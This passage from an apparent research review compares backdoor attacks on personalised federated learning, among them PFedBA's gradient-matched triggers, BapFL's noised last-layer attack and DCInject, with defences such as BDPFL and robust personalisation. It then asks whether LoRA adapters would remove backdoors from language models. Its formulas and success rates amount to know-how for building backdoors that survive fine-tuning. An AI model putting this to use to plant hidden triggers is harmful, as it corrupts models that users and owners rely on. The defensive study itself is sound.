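| N-BaIoT (network traffic) | 31.5–95.4% | 100% | 16.2–94.8% | 100% |

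Lyu and colleagues conclude that personalisation weakens the older attacks by making the model forget the trigger. The results on clothing pictures fit this best, since an unattacked model already gives the attacker's answer on about 10% of them. But the comparison covers only personalised models, so it doesn't show how much personalisation weakened the backdoors. On CIFAR-100 and N-BaIoT, all of the five older attacks except model replacement still worked at least 78% of the time after fine-tuning.

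PFedBA differs from these attacks in that it doesn't use a trigger fixed in advance. The attacker chooses where the trigger goes, for example an 8-by-8 patch in the middle of a 32-by-32 picture, and then calculates its pixels in two stages. The first stage looks for a pattern that the current shared model already tends to label as the attacker wants, so that planting the backdoor requires only small changes to the weights. The second adjusts the pattern $\Delta$ so that learning the hidden task changes the weights in nearly the same way as learning the main task:

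$$\min_{\Delta} \; \sum_{(x,y)} \left\| \nabla \ell(x_\Delta, \hat{y}) - \nabla \ell(x, y) \right\|$$

Here $x_\Delta$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ is its true label and $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. The attacker repeats the second stage whenever the server selects one of the malicious devices.

If the two gradients are close, their product in the earlier formula is positive, and each step of clean training tends to strengthen the backdoor. Roughly speaking, the model detects the trigger with the same features it uses for its ordinary work, so retraining on the owner's phone can't remove the backdoor without damaging that work. The attacker has to calculate the gradients from the malicious devices' data, so they match the gradients from any particular owner's photos only approximately.

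Both stages of the PFedBA attack contribute to its success. On Fashion-MNIST with private last layers, it succeeded more than 87% of the time against two server defences, but less than 27% of the time without gradient matching. Because the first stage looks for a pattern that already fools the model, the trigger also partly resembles an adversarial example, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove a model's vulnerability to those either.

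Repairing the model on the device helped only partly. Lyu and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. After this repair, PFedBA still worked 77.0% of the time on fine-tuned Fashion-MNIST models, compared with 19.4% for CerP, the older attack that was strongest when no defence was used.

### Attacking only the shared layers

Private last layers protect the owner because the attacker's last layer differs from theirs. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BapFL*, designed an attack to get around this. The malicious device first trains its whole model on clean pictures, so that its last layer resembles an honest one. It then adds random noise to that layer and, without training it further, trains only the shared layers on pictures with the trigger:

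$$\min_{\omega} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_{\text{hidden}}(\omega, \, \psi_a + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma)$$

The shared layers have weights $\omega$, the attacker's last layer has weights $\psi_a$, and each noisy copy of that last layer represents the last layer of one of the $N$ users. The shared layers must produce features that lead every copy to classify a picture with the trigger as the target class. A last layer that a user trains on clean pictures will then probably misclassify pictures with the trigger too.

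With two attackers among 50 devices, the backdoor worked 94.21% of the time on handwritten digits (MNIST), 80.93% on Fashion-MNIST and 58.89% on CIFAR-10. Without the noise, the rates were 78.46%, 71.52% and 49.3%. Fine-tuning the whole model on clean digits left the MNIST rate at 94.63%. Resetting and retraining the last layer lowered it only to 88.65%, because the backdoor was in the shared layers.

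Owners with unusual data were safer. The attack success rate on MNIST was 46.82% when the devices' digits differed most and 99.96% when they were fairly similar. Adversarial examples that an attacker crafts on one device to use on another show the same pattern.

Keeping more layers private also gives some protection. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues found that sharing six of a network's 11 layers instead of seven cut the success of older attacks by over 40% and lowered accuracy by only about 1%. Their own attack still had a 58.89% success rate with six shared layers. Sharing even fewer layers blocked more attacks but made the model much less accurate, because each device had to learn more from its own small dataset.

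### Why the experiments disagree

Newer results also contradict the finding that private batch-normalisation layers stop simple triggers. *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) reports that BadNet, an old attack, still worked 94.91% of the time against FedBN on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues had measured less than 20% for the same kind of attack on a similar network.

The attackers' influence varied widely across these studies. The table shows their average share of the updates the server received per round. Where a study didn't fix how often attackers took part, the figure assumes random selection.

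| Study | Malicious devices | Average share of updates | What the main attack controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 100 | 1% | Data |
| Lyu and colleagues | 10 of 100 | 10% | Data and training |
| Birhan and colleagues | 10 of 100 | 10% | Data and training |
| Ye and colleagues | 2 of 50, in every round once the attack starts | 40% | Data and training |

Having ten times as large a share may explain why BadNet did so much better against FedBN in the newer test. (The results of Lyu and colleagues don't help to settle this, because most of their CIFAR figures for FedBN are identical to those for fine-tuning.)

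When last layers are kept private, control over training seems to matter more than the number of attackers. In Ye and colleagues' MNIST test, when the two attackers poisoned their data but trained normally, the backdoor worked only 14.36% of the time, compared with 94.21% for BapFL. So the protection that Qin and colleagues found against an attacker who can only poison data held even when attackers supplied 40% of the updates.

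Keeping the last layers private doesn't always protect against a backdoor better than fine-tuning does. In one of the older attacks that Lyu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, ten devices independently trained on poisoned data. The attack succeeded 59.8% of the time with private last layers and 43.7% with fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues' trigger covered seven times as many pixels as the 3-by-3 grid that Qin and colleagues used, which may have made it easier to learn.

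One phone among millions would have far less than a 1% share, so these experiments are better evidence of whether a backdoor survives personalisation than of how likely an attacker is to plant one.

### Newer attacks and defences

Birhan and colleagues designed DCInject to survive personalisation by spreading the trigger over the whole picture, slightly changing its average brightness and adding faint noise. With FedBN, the attack worked 96.83% of the time on CIFAR-10, only about two points more than BadNet.

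The type of backdoor made a bigger difference after I-BAU, a method for making a model unlearn a backdoor. On one network, BadNet's success rate fell from 98.24% to 58.56%, while DCInject's fell from 98.20% to 90.30%. On another, BadNet's rate fell to 9.52%, while the rates for the two versions of DCInject were still 66.38% and 88.76%. A phone that could run I-BAU might therefore remove an older backdoor but not a newer one.

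In *BDPFL*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report much better results for a defence that works throughout federated training. Each device trains two models side by side, sending one to the server and keeping the other. Both learn from the device's labelled pictures and from each other's predictions. They also learn to produce similar heat maps, which show the areas of a picture that influenced an answer.

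The attack success rates below come from tests in which three of the ten devices in every round were malicious.

| Attack and dataset | No defence | BDPFL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BapFL, MNIST | 96.17% | 2.14% |
| BapFL, CIFAR-10 | 63.89% | 1.25% |
| PFedBA, MNIST | 98.72% | 3.67% |
| PFedBA, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 6.23% |

Accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly in all four cases. Zhu and colleagues also compared BDPFL with the tuning method of Qin and colleagues against four other attacks. The attacks still succeeded 18.54% to 54.93% of the time after tuning, compared with 0.97% to 3.74% with BDPFL.

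The heat maps may not be the main reason. The private model learns from the shared model's behaviour on clean pictures and doesn't appear to copy its weights, so a backdoor that only appears on pictures with a trigger has little chance to spread. In tests with another attack, the success rate still fell from 76–82% to 13–16% when the two models matched the raw outputs of their layers instead of heat maps.

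The method would be difficult to use on a phone. It needs memory for two models, and the private model has to learn from the owner's few photos without the benefit of shared weights. None of the existing attacks used in the tests was designed to defeat BDPFL. Zhu and colleagues also contradict themselves about the training. They write that the private model should give less weight to the shared model's deeper layers, where they expect backdoors to be, but their equation applies this reduction to the model that is sent back to the server.

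### How far to rely on the shared model

Another option is to let other users influence the personal model less. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, worked out when this pays off. User $i$ minimises a mixture of two losses:

$$\min_{\theta_i} \; (1-\lambda)\, L_i(\theta_i) + \lambda \, L_{\mathcal{C}}(\theta_i)$$

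$L_i$ is the loss on the user's own data, and $L_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the average loss across all honest users. With $\lambda = 0$ the user learns alone, and with $\lambda = 1$ all honest users learn the same model. The user doesn't know which users are honest, so they have to estimate $L_{\mathcal{C}}$ with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean.

The simplest case is estimating an average, such as how many photos a person takes per day. Each user has $m$ measurements with variance $\sigma^2$. With many users, the mixture that minimises the paper's upper bound on the error is about

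$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{\sigma^2/m}{(1+\kappa)\,\sigma^2/m + D^2 + \kappa \Delta^2}$$

$D$ is the distance between this user's true average and that of the honest users as a group, $\Delta^2$ measures how much honest users differ, and $\kappa$ grows with the share of attackers. Allouah and colleagues simulated 600 users with 20 measurements each, $\sigma = 15$, and true averages that typically differed from the group's by 2. With these values, $\lambda^*$ is 0.74 without attackers, 0.59 with 100 and 0.49 with 150. With 200 measurements per user and 100 attackers, $\lambda^*$ would be only 0.18, because users with plenty of data gain little from others.

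For classifiers they derive a similar rule, leaving out constants. A user should learn alone if

$$\Phi > \sqrt{P/m}$$

where $\Phi$ measures how much the user's data differ from everyone else's, $P$ is the complexity of the model and $m$ is the number of the user's examples. Otherwise some collaboration helps, but less of it as the share of attackers grows or honest users' gradients differ more. For 48 photos and a last layer with a complexity of 1,000, the right-hand side is about 4.6, while the loss in this analysis can differ by at most 1. The photo app's owner would therefore still benefit from the shared model. The proof assumes a convex loss, so this is only a rough guide for neural networks.

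In tests on handwritten digits with 20 users, nine of them malicious, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy even with a robust rule. Relying less on the other users improved accuracy substantially. With three or six attackers and little data per user, a value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 worked best.

However, these attackers reversed the signs of their updates, which makes the model visibly worse. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, so an owner who chose $\lambda$ by checking accuracy on their own photos would not notice it. Qin and colleagues made Ditto's pull towards the shared model ten times weaker. The backdoor worked only slightly less often, and the personal models learned much more slowly.

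### Adapters for language models

All of these experiments used classifiers, so they don't show whether training an adapter on someone's messages would remove a backdoor from a language model. The mechanics suggest that it often wouldn't. LoRA freezes the original weights $W_0$, so a backdoor stored there remains, and the adapter would have to learn to cancel it. For a layer whose output has gradient $g$, the gradient for the adapter's matrix $A$ is

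$$\nabla_A \ell = B^{\top} g \, x^{\top}$$

If one of the inputs in $x$ is nonzero only when the trigger appears, training on clean messages leaves the weights in $A$ that multiply it at their random starting values. The adapter may still change the model's response to the trigger by accident, but training on the owner's messages does not push it towards removing the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues trained a software agent on poisoned text, and its backdoor survived the developer's later training on clean data. That training changed the model far more than training on a few hundred of a user's messages would, so the result is some evidence that retraining on a user's own data would not remove a backdoor.

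Resetting the last layer isn't a practical remedy here either. In a language model, that layer turns internal activity into words, and one person's messages aren't enough to retrain it on a phone for a whole vocabulary.

*ProtegoFed* (2026) describes a defence for groups that fine-tune a language model together. It assumes that all participants are honest and want to remove poisoned examples from their own data before these corrupt the shared model. A user who has already downloaded a corrupted model would need a different defence.
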